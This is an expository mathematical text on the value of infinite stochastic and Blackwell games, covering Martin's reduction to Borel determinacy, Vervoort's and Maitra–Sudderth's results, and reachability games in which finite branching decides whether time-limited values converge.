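Vervoort handles a $G_\delta$ set $D$ by enlarging it to an open set. $D$ consists of the plays that pass through infinitely many members of some set $H$ of histories. Let $v$ be the infimum of the values of all open sets that contain $D$. For each $i$, a shortened game stops at the $i$-th visit to $H$ and pays the Maximizer the same infimum, computed for the play that remains. Vervoort shows that each shortened game has lower value $v$, and that one Maximizer strategy guarantees $v - \varepsilon$ in all of them at once. No payment exceeds 1, so under this strategy the $i$-th visit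 happens with probability at least $v - \varepsilon$. This holds for every $i$, so infinitely many visits also happen with probability at least $v - \varepsilon$. The lower value of $D$ is therefore at least $v$. Its upper value is at most $v$, because every open set that contains $D$ is at least as good for the Maximizer.

Vervoort extended determinacy to countable unions $D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \cdots$ of $G_\delta$ sets. The proof enlarges the sets to open sets one at a time, with the $i$-th enlargement raising the lower value of the whole objective by at most $\varepsilon/2^i$. The union of the enlarged sets is open, so it has a value, and this value is at most $\varepsilon$ above the original lower value. The proof of this bound uses finite move sets to ensure that the values of the finite unions converge to the value of the infinite union. Since the enlarged objective contains the original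 one, the original upper value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the lower value. The argument shows that the game has a value but, as Vervoort notes, does not produce an epsilon-optimal strategy.

### Turn-based games and Borel determinacy

Martin's 1998 proof handles all levels of Borel sets together, rather than continuing one level at a time. It reduces the question to his 1975 theorem about turn-based games.

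That theorem, Borel determinacy, concerns games in which two players alternate, see every move and do not randomise. The first player wins if the play lies in a set $W$, and otherwise the second player wins. If $W$ is Borel, one player has a winning strategy, meaning a pure strategy that wins against every reply. The players may have any number of moves to choose from at each turn, even uncountably many.

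David Gale and Frank Stewart had proved this for open and closed sets in 1953. Suppose that $W$ is closed and the second player has no winning strategy. Then the first player can always move so that the second player still has none. If the play ended up outside $W$, some finite history would already have ruled out $W$, because the complement of a closed set is open. The second player would win from that history with any moves, so the play cannot have reached it. For other Borel sets, avoiding lost positions is not enough, because a player who has to reach a target can stay in winning positions forever without reaching it.

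### The auxiliary game

For each number $v$ between 0 and 1, Martin builds a turn-based game whose winner shows on which side of $v$ the value of the original game lies. The version below follows Maitra and Sudderth's *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*. We rescale the payoff so that $0 \le f \le 1$, and call the players of the turn-based game the Proposer and the Challenger. The Proposer tries to show that the original game is worth at least $v$.

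1. The Proposer assigns a promise $\varphi_1(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 to every pair of moves. The one-round game with these promises as payoffs must have value at least $v$.
2. The Challenger picks a pair $(x_1,y_1)$, and $r_1 = \varphi_1(x_1,y_1)$ becomes the running promise.
3. The Proposer assigns new promises $\varphi_2(x,y)$, which must form a matrix with value at least $r_1$. The Challenger picks $(x_2,y_2)$, the running promise becomes $r_2 = \varphi_2(x_2,y_2)$, and so on forever.

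The Proposer wins if

$$f\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2),\ldots\big) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} r_n.$$

The limit inferior on the right is the largest number $L$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the running promise eventually stays above $L - \varepsilon$. The Challenger chooses moves for both sides of the original game. No move is random, and probability enters only through the values of the matrices. The Proposer prefers small promises because they are easy to keep, but the rules require matrices with high enough values.

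In an example of Vervoort's, each side says "Stop" or "Continue" in every round, and the game goes on as long as both say "Continue". If exactly one side says "Stop", the Maximizer wins. If both say it in the same round, or nobody ever says it, the Minimizer wins. The Maximizer can win with probability $1 - 1/n$ by choosing a round from 1 to $n$ at random to stop in, since the Minimizer has to guess that round to win.

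At $v = 3/4$ the Proposer wins the auxiliary game. The Proposer always promises 1 if exactly one side stops and 0 if both do, which are the true payoffs. The promise for the case where both continue falls from round to round:

| Round | Running promise before the round | Promise if both continue | Maximizer's optimal probability of "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
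| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In round 1, for example, a Maximizer who stops with probability 1/4 expects 3/4 if the Minimizer stops, and $1/4 + 3/4 \times 2/3 = 3/4$ if the Minimizer continues. From round 4 on, the Proposer promises 0 in every unfinished game, and keeps that promise even if nobody ever stops. With longer tables of the same kind, the Proposer wins for every $v$ below 1.

At $v = 1$ the Challenger wins. If the Proposer promises anything positive for the case where both stop, the Challenger picks that case. The payoff is then 0, and the Challenger can keep the promises from falling, because a matrix worth at least $r$ always has an entry of at least $r$. If the Proposer promises 0 for that case, the matrix can be worth 1 only if the Maximizer continues with probability 1 and the promise for both continuing is 1. The Challenger then picks "Continue" for both sides in every round, so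 the promise stays at 1 while the payoff is 0. The original game has value 1, but the Maximizer has no optimal strategy. Correspondingly, the Proposer wins for $v$ below 1 but not at $v = 1$.

If a Proposer's strategy wins at $v$, it also wins at every smaller number. Let $\tilde v$ be the supremum of the numbers at which the Proposer has a winning strategy. The Proposer then has a winning strategy at every number below $\tilde v$ and at none above it. When $f$ is Borel, the Proposer's winning condition defines a Borel set, so Borel determinacy implies that the Challenger has a winning strategy at every number above $\tilde v$. It remains to show that the lower value is at least $\tilde v$ and the upper value is at most $\tilde v$.

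### From winning strategies to bounds on the value

Suppose that the Proposer has a winning strategy at $v$. The Maximizer can use it as a guide in the original game. The strategy supplies the promises $\varphi_1$, and the Maximizer plays an optimal mixture for that matrix. When both sides see the pair $(x_1,y_1)$ that they have played, the Maximizer treats it as the Challenger's pick and looks up the next promises $\varphi_2$. Whatever the Minimizer does,

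$$E[r_{n+1} \mid \text{history up to round } n] \;\ge\; r_n, \qquad r_0 = v.$$

Probabilists call such a sequence a submartingale. A bounded submartingale converges with probability 1, and the expectation of its limit is the limit of its expectations, which here is at least $v$. Since the Proposer's strategy wins on every play, $f$ is at least the limit of the promises. Therefore $E(f) \ge v$, and the lower value is at least $v$.

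The other direction is harder because a winning strategy for the Challenger gives a reply to each list of promises, while the Minimizer needs a matrix game to play. Maitra and Sudderth construct the matrix from the Challenger's replies. For each pair $(x,y)$, let $\psi(x,y)$ be the infimum of the promises $\varphi(x,y)$ over all legal lists $\varphi$ to which the Challenger replies with $(x,y)$. If the Challenger never replies with that pair, let $\psi(x,y) = 1$.

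The matrix $\psi$ has value at most $v$. Suppose its value were $v + \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. The Proposer could then subtract $\varepsilon$ from every entry, replacing negative results by 0, and the new list would still have value at least $v$. This list would therefore be legal, and the Challenger would reply with some pair. If the promise for that pair were 0, the Proposer could promise 0 forever and win, which contradicts the assumption that the Challenger's strategy is winning. If the promise were positive, it would be $\varepsilon$ less than $\psi$ at that pair, which contradicts the fact that $\psi$ is a lower bound for all the promises that draw this reply.

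The Minimizer therefore plays an optimal mixture for $\psi$, and the expected entry is at most $v$. After the round, the Minimizer chooses a legal list of promises to which the Challenger replies with the pair actually played, and whose promise for that pair is within $\delta/2$ of $\psi$. The Minimizer treats this list as the Proposer's first move and repeats the construction from there, with errors $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on. If the two sides play a pair that the Challenger would never give as a reply, the Minimizer sets the running promise to 1 from then on. The expected running promise never exceeds $v + \delta$. By Fatou's lemma (the expectation of a limit inferior is at most the limit inferior of the expectations), the expected limit inferior of the promises is also at most $v + \delta$. The Challenger's strategy wins, so $f$ is at most the limit inferior of the promises, which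 also holds when the promise is 1. Hence $E(f) \le v + \delta$, and since $\delta$ is arbitrary, the upper value is at most $v$.

Together these bounds give

$$\tilde v \;\le\; \sup_\sigma \inf_\pi E_{\sigma,\pi}(f) \;\le\; \inf_\pi \sup_\sigma E_{\sigma,\pi}(f) \;\le\; \tilde v,$$

so all four numbers are equal.

A player can thus play an infinite game well by playing one matrix game well at each history. A function that assigns a number to each history makes this possible. Flesch and Solan (2023) call it the Martin function in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, and use it to show that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ each player has a single strategy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee in every subgame, including subgames reached only after a mistake.

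The true values of the subgames cannot always be used as promises. In the stopping game, every unfinished position has value 1. In the matrix of true values, the Maximizer's only optimal move is "Continue", but a Maximizer who always continues loses if the Minimizer does too. The promises in the table are lower than the true values, which is why a Maximizer who follows them stops in time.

### Where the proof needs finite move sets

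The proof needs finite move sets because every one-round game in it must have a value. The Maximizer needs a mixture that guarantees the running promise, so the lower value of $\varphi$ must be high enough, and the Minimizer needs a mixture that holds the payoff down, so the upper value of $\psi$ must be low enough. When the move sets are finite, von Neumann's theorem makes the lower and upper values of each one-round game equal. Borel determinacy itself allows move sets of any size, and the Proposer already chooses from uncountably many lists of promises.

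This step fails for Wald's game, in which each side names a whole number and the larger one wins. Suppose the rules of the auxiliary game require the promises to have a high enough lower value. The Proposer's winning strategies then still give the Maximizer guarantees, but the Minimizer's half of the proof fails. At $v = 1/2$ the Challenger wins, and the subtraction argument shows that $\psi$ has lower value at most 1/2. But a Challenger who wants to win never picks a pair with payoff 1, so $\psi$ is 1 at all those pairs and its upper value is 1. The Minimizer therefore cannot turn $\psi$ into a strategy. If the rules require a high enough upper value instead, the Minimizer's half works but the Maximizer's half fails, because the Proposer can win at $v = 1$ by promising the true payoffs.

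When both sides have infinitely many moves, the auxiliary game therefore gives either the lower value or the upper value, depending on its rules. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues write the rule with the upper value, so their theorems concern only the upper value. These theorems cover games with countably many moves and more than two players, where a common value may not exist.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a game with countable move sets has a value if at every history at least one side has finitely many moves, even if that side differs between histories. In such a round, Wald's theorem of 1945 replaces von Neumann's. The side with infinitely many moves may have no optimal mixture, but it can come within $\varepsilon/2^n$ of the best guarantee in round $n$ and so lose at most $\varepsilon$ overall. If both sides have infinitely many moves, even a simple payoff does not guarantee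 a value. The winner of Wald's game is known after one round, so its objective is both open and closed, yet the gap is still 1.

### Chance moves and larger state spaces

Maitra and Sudderth state the theorem for stochastic games. If the set of states is countable, each side has a finite set of actions, and the payoff is a bounded Borel function of the entire sequence of actions and states, then the game has a value from every starting state. Flesch and Solan point out that the action sets may vary with the state, as long as each is finite.

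The proof hardly changes. The Proposer now makes a promise $\varphi(a,b,s')$ for every pair of actions and every next state $s'$, and the matrix entry for $a$ and $b$ is the average of these promises over the next state. As in games with finitely many rounds, a chance move may lead to infinitely many states. In a turn-based stochastic game, the player whose turn it is may also have infinitely many successors to choose from, because the other side has no choice to make and so counts as the side with finitely many actions.

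When the state space is uncountable, strategies must be measurable for the probabilities of plays to be defined. This is no restriction with countably many states and finitely many actions, because there are then only countably many histories. The proof builds strategies for the stochastic game from winning strategies for the turn-based game, and Maitra and Sudderth did not know whether measurable winning strategies always exist in the turn-based game. They left open whether the theorem holds when the state and action sets are Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, even if one also assumes compactness and continuity.

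Finitely additive probabilities avoid this problem because they can assign a probability to every subset. *Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs* (Maitra and Sudderth, 1998) proves that a game with arbitrary state and action spaces has a value if its law of motion is finitely additive and its payoff is bounded and Borel measurable. The proof is nearly the same as for countable state spaces.

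This does not contradict Wald's game, where the result of finitely additive mixtures depends on which player's number is averaged over first. The theory therefore needs a fixed rule for computing expectations, and Maitra and Sudderth (1993), in *Finitely Additive and Measurable Stochastic Games*, use the one that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed for gambling problems. A value found this way may not carry over to play with ordinary probabilities, but the 1993 paper describes a case where it does. Ordinary and finitely additive strategies give the same value if the payoff is a limit superior of numbers attached to the histories and the law of motion satisfies a suitable continuity condition.

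### Approximating an objective by simpler ones

The auxiliary game also shows that, when the move sets are finite, for any Borel objective $W$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a compact set $C$ inside $W$ whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the value of $W$. A Maximizer who accepts a loss of $\varepsilon$ can therefore aim for the much simpler objective $C$. Shmaya credits an early form of this result, for the lower value, to Maitra, Roger Purves and Sudderth. Probability measures on compact metric spaces have the same property, which *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) calls inner regularity.

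Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find the set $C$ by adding two rules to the auxiliary game. The Challenger may pick only pairs with a positive promise, and to win, the Proposer must also ensure that the payoff is positive. Suppose the Proposer has a winning strategy at $v$, and let $C$ be the set of plays that the Challenger can bring about against that strategy. The Proposer wins every play in $C$, so $C$ is contained in $W$. Any play outside $C$ leaves it at some finite round by reaching a pair with promise 0, so $C$ is closed. A Maximizer who follows the promises keeps the play in $C$ with probability at least $v$, up to any small error, because the promises are 0 outside $C$. If the move sets are finite, the space of plays is compact, and so is its closed subset $C$.

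For example, if the Maximizer wants to match coins infinitely often, we can replace this objective with the stricter one of matching at least once in the first four rounds, at least once in the next five, at least once in the next six, and so on. The new objective is closed, because a play that violates it does so by the end of some block. A Maximizer who tosses a fair coin in every round fails to match in successive blocks with probabilities 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 1/8. The closed objective therefore has value at least 7/8, and longer blocks bring the value arbitrarily close to 1. In general, a Maximizer with a closed objective only has to avoid a fixed set of finite histories, however complicated the original objective was.

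Exchanging the players' roles shows that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, every Borel objective is contained in an open objective whose value is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Vervoort had proved this for countable unions of $G_\delta$ sets and then conjectured it for all Borel sets.

If the Minimizer may open with any whole number, closed sets still approximate the value, but compact sets may not. For example, if the Maximizer wins every play, the value is 1. But a compact set of plays contains only finitely many opening moves, so the Minimizer can leave it by naming a number larger than all of them, and every compact set therefore has value 0.

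Even with finite move sets, the values of an increasing sequence of sets need not converge to the value of their union, whereas probabilities always do. For a counterexample, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues let the Minimizer alone choose the play. Take infinitely many different plays $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that converge to some play, and let $C_n$ be the set of all plays except $p_n, p_{n+1}, \ldots$. The Minimizer avoids $C_n$ by choosing $p_n$, so each $C_n$ has value 0. But the union of the sets $C_n$ contains every play, so it has value 1.

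General payoffs are also harder to approximate than objectives. Upper semicontinuous payoffs generalise the payoffs of closed objectives, but a game that Sylvain Sorin analysed shows that they cannot approximate every bounded Borel payoff from below. In each round both sides choose 0 or 1. The first time the Maximizer chooses 1, the payoff is fixed at 2 if the Minimizer also chose 1 in that round and at 0 otherwise. If the Maximizer never chooses 1, the payoff is the limit superior of the fraction of rounds in which the Minimizer has chosen 0. The value is 2/3, and the Minimizer can keep the expected payoff to at most 2/3 by choosing 0 with probability 2/3 in every round.

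Let $g$ be an upper semicontinuous payoff that never exceeds the true one. If the Maximizer waits forever, $g$ is at most 1. By compactness, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a round $t$ such that $g$ is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ whenever the Maximizer waits until $t$. Suppose the Minimizer chooses 0 until then and tosses a fair coin afterwards. A Maximizer who acts early gets at most 0, one who acts late gets at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on average, and one who never acts gets at most 1/2, so the value of $g$ is at most 1/2. Maitra and Sudderth show that limits superior of numbers attached to the histories can approximate the value of any bounded Borel payoff from below and above.

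### No algorithm, and payoffs beyond the Borel sets

The proof does not show how to compute the value. It defines $\tilde v$ by which player wins an infinite turn-based game for each $v$, and Borel determinacy guarantees only that one of the players has a winning strategy. Maitra and Sudderth contrast this with the case of payoffs that are limits superior, where an earlier proof also gives an algorithm. Approximating a Borel payoff by such limits does not help, because the approximating numbers are the promises in a winning strategy, which would have to be found first.

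The Borel condition cannot simply be dropped under the usual axioms of set theory. If an objective is not measurable, its probability may be undefined, so Vervoort uses the largest probability of a measurable set inside the objective for the lower value, and the smallest probability of a measurable set containing it for the upper value. Suppose that in each round both sides choose 0 or 1, and the round produces the binary digit 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. The digits form a number between 0 and 1, and the Maximizer wins if it belongs to a fixed set $S$. If either side tosses a fair coin in every round, the number is uniformly distributed whatever the other side does. The lower value is thus at most the inner measure of $S$, the largest length of a measurable set inside it, and the upper value is at least the outer measure, the smallest length of a measurable set containing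 it. The axiom of choice implies that there are sets $S$ whose inner and outer measures differ, and for any such set the game has no value.

One can instead give up the axiom of choice. Vervoort proposed the axiom of Blackwell determinacy, under which every game with finite move sets and a bounded payoff has a value in this extended sense. By the argument above, it implies that every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. It resembles the older axiom of determinacy, under which one player has a winning strategy in every turn-based game with countably many moves. Löwe (2004), in *The Simulation Technique and Its Applications to Infinitary Combinatorics*, explains how the two are related. Martin's reduction to turn-based games shows that the older axiom implies the newer one. Martin conjectured the converse, which Löwe lists as an open problem. Martin, Itay Neeman and Vervoort had by then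 proved that if either axiom is consistent, so is the other.

### A machine-checked proof of Borel determinacy

The most demanding ingredient of Martin's theorem is Borel determinacy. Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, proved it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks that every step of a proof follows from its rules. The project has about 5,000 lines, more than half of which formalise Martin's argument rather than the definitions. Earlier formalisations of infinite games had not gone beyond closed sets.

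Manthe follows a proof that Martin published in 1985, which uses unravelability, a property stronger than determinacy. A game is unravelable if one can replace it with a larger game in which finitely many moves settle the winner and whose winning strategies translate back into winning strategies for the original. The proof needs this stronger property because the union of two determined sets need not be determined, so one cannot prove the theorem by building up the Borel sets and checking only determinacy at each stage.

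Martin unravels a game with a closed winning set by having the first player announce a strategy along with the opening move. This strategy may leave several options open at each position. The second player then either names a finite continuation, compatible with that strategy, after which the second player is sure to win, or announces a strategy that is sure to lose against the first player's. Both players must then do as they announced, so the winner is known after two moves. For a countable union, Martin unravels the sets one after another, each time leaving a longer beginning of the game unchanged. In the limit of these games the union becomes an open set, and one more unravelling settles the winner.

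Each unravelling replaces a set of moves by one about as large as the collection of all its subsets. The proof repeats this through all the levels of Borel sets. Because this needs extremely large sets, Borel determinacy requires more of standard set theory than most theorems do. *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024) gives a shorter pen-and-paper proof using games with "taboos", which are finite plays that count as lost for one of the players whatever the winning set is.

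Manthe's theorem covers games without chance in which two players alternate moves, see everything and do not randomise. It does not cover Martin's step from these games to games with simultaneous moves, including the probability measure on plays, the use of von Neumann's theorem and the convergence of the promises. The formal proof also covers only Borel sets. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove determinacy for the next natural class, the analytic sets (continuous images of Borel sets), without additional axioms.

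## Finite branching and the exchange of strategies with time horizons

By Martin's theorem, every turn-based reachability game on countably many states has a value, even if the players can choose among infinitely many successors. The theorem leaves open how this value relates to the values of the games that stop after a fixed number of steps. Every play that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, but whether the values of the time-limited games approach that of the unlimited game as the number of steps grows depends on how many successors the Minimizer can choose from.

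Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues worked this out in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games* (2010), while studying games whose states are the contents of an unbounded stack. They also gave an elementary proof, independent of Martin's, that reachability games have a value.

### The one-step operator

Let $T$ be the set of target states, and let $f$ assign a number between 0 and 1 to every state. The one-step operator $\Phi$ turns $f$ into a new function of the same kind:

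$$\Phi(f)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T, \\ \sup_u f(u) & \text{if the Maximizer owns } s, \\ \inf_u f(u) & \text{if the Minimizer owns } s, \\ \sum_u p(s,u) f(u) & \text{if } s \text{ is a chance state.} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ ranges over the successors of $s$, and $p(s,u)$ is the probability that chance moves from $s$ to $u$. Outside $T$, $\Phi(f)(s)$ is the value of a one-step game that starts in $s$ and whose payoff is $f$ at the state reached. With finite branching, the supremum and infimum are a maximum and a minimum.

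A fixed point is a function with $\Phi(f) = f$. There may be many. Take the gambler who wins a coin with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, and let ruin be the target. The fixed points satisfy $f(0) = 1$ and

$$f(n) = 0.6\,f(n+1) + 0.4\,f(n-1).$$

The solutions between 0 and 1 are $f(n) = c + (1-c)(2/3)^n$ for any $c$ from 0 to 1. The true probability of ruin, $(2/3)^n$, is the smallest of them. Brázdil and colleagues proved that the value of a reachability game is the least fixed point of $\Phi$, whether the branching is finite or infinite. *Computing the smallest fixed point of order-preserving nonexpansive mappings* (2008) credits Jerzy Filar and Koos Vrieze with a similar theorem for stochastic games with nonnegative rewards.

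### Why the least fixed point is the value

The proof has two halves. One shows that the lower value is a fixed point, and the other that the upper value is at most as large as any fixed point. It follows that the upper value is at most the lower value, so the two are equal, and no fixed point is smaller. (Brázdil and colleagues get the least fixed point from the Knaster–Tarski theorem on monotone operators and prove the second half only for it, but their argument works for every fixed point.)

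For the first half, let $g_\sigma(u)$ be the probability of reaching $T$ that the Maximizer's strategy $\sigma$ guarantees from state $u$. The lower value of $u$ is then $\sup_\sigma g_\sigma(u)$. At a Maximizer state the equation is clear, because the Maximizer picks a successor and then plays from there. At a Minimizer state we need

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_u g_\sigma(u) = \inf_u \sup_\sigma g_\sigma(u).$$

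The left side is the lower value of the current state, because the Maximizer commits to a strategy before the Minimizer picks $u$. The right side is the infimum of the successors' lower values. The proof exchanges a supremum and an infimum at this step.

The left side is never larger than the right. The reverse inequality holds because the Maximizer sees the Minimizer's choice before replying, as in a turn-based game with finitely many rounds. For any $\delta > 0$, let $\bar\sigma$ be the strategy of waiting for the Minimizer to pick a successor $u$ and then playing within $\delta$ of the best guarantee from $u$. This single strategy is near-optimal from every successor, however many there are. The same $\bar\sigma$ proves the equation at chance states.

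The Maximizer can likewise combine strategies for all the states of the game into one that is near-optimal wherever the play begins, but must remember the starting state to follow it. Kiefer and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on reachability, show that even with finite branching, some games have no memoryless strategy that is near-optimal from every state at once. One bit of memory is always enough if the branching is finite.

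For the second half, let $f$ be any fixed point and $\varepsilon > 0$. If the Minimizer makes the $k$-th move, from a state $s$, it picks a successor $u$ with $f(u) \le f(s) + \varepsilon/2^k$. Such a $u$ exists because $f(s)$ is the infimum of $f$ over the successors of $s$. The play stops when it reaches $T$. Whatever the Maximizer does, the expected value of $f$ rises by at most $\varepsilon/2^k$ in step $k$, so it never exceeds $f(s_0) + \varepsilon$. Since $f$ is 1 on $T$ and at least 0 elsewhere, the probability of reaching $T$ within $n$ steps is also at most $f(s_0) + \varepsilon$. This holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever reaching $T$ has the same bound.

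The Maximizer cannot copy this method by moving to states where $f$ is high, because the play may then stay among such states forever without reaching the target. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (Brožek, 2011) gives an example in which the Maximizer passes through stages 0, 1, 2, … and may stop at any of them. Stopping at stage $i$ wins with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. Every stage has value 1, so continuing never lowers the value, but a Maximizer who always continues never reaches the target.

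### Games with a time limit

Let $v_n(s)$ be the value of the game in which the Maximizer has to reach $T$ within $n$ steps. Then $v_0$ is 1 on $T$ and 0 elsewhere, and $v_{n+1} = \Phi(v_n)$ by backward induction. For the gambler with one coin, $v_1$ is 0.4, $v_3$ is 0.496 and $v_5$ is about 0.542, and the values converge to 2/3 as $n$ grows.

More time never hurts the Maximizer, so $v_n(s)$ increases with $n$ to a limit $v_\infty(s)$, which is at most the value. The value is the least fixed point of $\Phi$, so if $v_\infty$ is a fixed point, it equals the value. It remains to check whether applying $\Phi$ commutes with taking the limit.

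At a Maximizer state it does, since both orders give the supremum of $v_n(u)$ over all $n$ and $u$. At a chance state it does too, by the monotone convergence theorem for sums. At a Minimizer state with finitely many successors $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, the claim is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \min_j v_n(u_j) = \min_j \lim_{n\to\infty} v_n(u_j).$$

The left side is at most the right side because $v_n \le v_\infty$. For the other direction, fix $\delta > 0$. For each $j$, choose $N_j$ such that $v_n(u_j) \ge v_\infty(u_j) - \delta$ for all $n \ge N_j$, and let $N$ be the largest of $N_1, \ldots, N_k$. For $n \ge N$, the inequality holds at every successor, so the minimum of $v_n$ over the successors is within $\delta$ of the minimum of $v_\infty$. The proof uses finite branching only here, to ensure that the $N_j$ have a maximum.

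Brázdil and colleagues assume that every state has finitely many successors, but the argument still holds if only the Minimizer's states do. In *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) prove that $v_n$ converges to the value even with simultaneous moves, provided the Minimizer has finitely many actions in each state. For each fixed mixture of the Maximizer's actions, they exchange the limit with the minimum over the Minimizer's actions, and then take the supremum over mixtures.

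Convergence can be slow, and the theorem gives no rate. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) notes that even in a finite simultaneous-move game, the limit can be irrational and value iteration may never reach it.

### When the Minimizer can pick any number

Kiefer and colleagues' 2022 paper has a simple game in which the convergence fails. The Minimizer picks a whole number $n$, and the play then takes $n$ further steps along a chain to the target. Nobody has any other choice to make. The play always reaches the target, so the value is 1. But if the Maximizer has only $N$ steps, the Minimizer picks $n = N$, and the play arrives one step too late. Every $v_N$ is therefore 0 at the starting state:

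$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \inf_\pi P_\pi(\text{reach } T \text{ within } N \text{ steps}) = 0, \qquad \inf_\pi \lim_{N\to\infty} P_\pi(\text{reach } T \text{ within } N \text{ steps}) = 1.$$

In this example, the game has value 0 with a time limit and value 1 without one, and neither version has a duality gap. The values differ because a Minimizer who knows the time limit can choose a strategy that outlasts it, but no single strategy outlasts every time limit. The Minimizer's choice of strategy therefore cannot be exchanged with the limit over time horizons.

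In the proof above, the successors' numbers $N_j$ now grow without bound, so no $N$ works for all of them. The limit $v_\infty$ is 1 everywhere on the chain but 0 at the start, so it is not a fixed point, and applying $\Phi$ once more gives the correct value. Maitra and Sudderth studied iterations that continue in this way from the limit of all the finite rounds. Their rounds are numbered by the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. According to *On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014), such an iteration reaches the optimal cost at some countable ordinal if a single player minimises a sum of nonnegative costs and the states and controls are countable.

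If the Maximizer owns the starting state instead, the exchange still holds despite infinite branching. The Maximizer picks 1 and the play reaches the target in two steps, so $v_2 = 1$.

### The mirror example for safety

Suppose now that the Maximizer wants to avoid $T$ and picks $n$, after which the play reaches $T$ after $n$ steps. For any time limit $N$, the Maximizer can stay out of $T$ for $N$ steps by picking $n = N$, so the limited game has value 1. Every play eventually reaches $T$, so the unlimited game has value 0.

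| Maximizer's objective | Values as the time limit grows | Whose infinite branching can break convergence | Pick-a-number example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Increase | The Minimizer's | 0 at every limit, but value 1 |
| Safety | Decrease | The Maximizer's | 1 at every limit, but value 0 |

In both cases, convergence depends on the branching of the player who wants to avoid the target.

Infinite branching can also make good strategies more complicated when the values do converge. In an example from Kiefer and colleagues' paper on memoryless strategies, the Maximizer repeatedly picks a number $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. Each time, the play falls into a bad state with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$ and otherwise returns to the choice. A Maximizer who picks $k$, then $k+1$, then $k+2$ and so on runs a total risk of at most $2^{-k}$, so the safety value is 1, with or without a time limit. But a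 memoryless strategy runs the same positive risk every time, so the play eventually falls into the bad state with probability 1. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) uses a similar game to prove that no finite amount of memory is enough for near-optimal safety play.

If the Maximizer has finitely many actions in every state, some memoryless strategy is optimal for safety from all states. The mixtures of finitely many actions form a compact set, so in each state some mixture attains the supremum.

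### What finite branching gives each player

We return to reachability and assume that the Minimizer chooses among finitely many successors in each state. The infimum over successors is then a minimum, so the second half of the fixed-point proof works with $\varepsilon = 0$. The resulting Minimizer strategy always moves to a successor with the same value as the current state. It uses no memory or randomness and is optimal from every state.

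Without finite branching, the Minimizer may have to allow errors $\varepsilon/2^k$ that depend on the number of steps so far. Counting the steps is then enough memory for near-optimal play. Brožek shows that the Minimizer has an optimal strategy if every Minimizer state has a successor of equal value, which is a weaker condition than finite branching. The strategies that are optimal everywhere are exactly those that use only such successors.

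The Maximizer gets a time bound. Pick $n$ so that $v_n(s)$ is greater than the value minus $\varepsilon$, and let $\sigma$ be a strategy that is good enough in the $n$-step game. Then

$$P_{s,\sigma,\pi}(\text{reach } T \text{ within } n \text{ steps}) > \text{value}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

An ordinary near-optimal strategy also reaches the target with high enough probability, but the time it takes may depend on the Minimizer's reply. Here the Maximizer can fix the strategy and the deadline in advance. When the Minimizer picks the length of the chain, the Maximizer is sure to win but cannot fix any deadline in advance.

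In their 2022 paper, Kiefer and colleagues use the time bound to find a near-optimal strategy without memory. If all branching is finite, the play can visit only finitely many states in $n$ steps. Making the Maximizer lose on leaving this set gives a finite game whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the original game's value. Anne Condon had shown that in finite turn-based reachability games the Maximizer has an optimal strategy without memory or randomness. Such a strategy for the finite game guarantees at least as much in the original game. If chance states have infinitely many successors, one first discards outcomes with a small total probability. The finite set depends on where the play starts, so the strategy may be poor from other states.

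This fails if the Minimizer can have infinitely many successors to choose from. The same paper constructs a turn-based game in which the Maximizer never has more than two options and can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. But if the Maximizer uses only a step counter and finite memory, the Minimizer can make the probability of reaching the target smaller than any $\varepsilon > 0$. If in every play the Minimizer chooses among infinitely many successors only finitely often, one bit of memory is again enough for the Maximizer.

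Finite branching does not guarantee the Maximizer an optimal strategy. Each of Brožek's stages has at most two successors, yet the Maximizer can only approach the value there, not attain it. This asymmetry between the players matters for winning at an exact threshold.

### Compactness and König's lemma

By König's lemma, a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with finitely many children, has an infinite branch. If a pure Maximizer strategy in a finitely branching game without chance reaches the target against every reply, the histories under that strategy that have not yet reached the target form a tree with no infinite branch. This tree is therefore finite, and its depth gives a deadline by which the strategy reaches the target. If the Minimizer can delay the target by any finite number of steps, the tree can have branches of every finite length but no infinite one, because the node where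 the Minimizer picks the number has infinitely many children.

When there are chance moves, we use compactness to extend this argument to probabilities. With finite branching, the set of the Minimizer's randomised strategies is compact, like the set of pure strategies in a Blackwell game. For a fixed $\sigma$, let $p_n(\pi)$ be the probability of reaching $T$ within $n$ steps. The function $p_n$ is continuous because it depends only on the first $n$ steps.

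Suppose that for every $n$ the Minimizer has a strategy with $p_n(\pi) \le c$. The sets of such strategies are closed and nonempty, and they shrink as $n$ grows, because $p_n$ increases with $n$. By compactness they have a common member $\pi^*$. Against $\pi^*$ the play reaches $T$ within $n$ steps with probability at most $c$ for every $n$, so it reaches $T$ at all with probability at most $c$. Hence

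$$\min_\pi \lim_{n\to\infty} p_n(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \min_\pi p_n(\pi).$$

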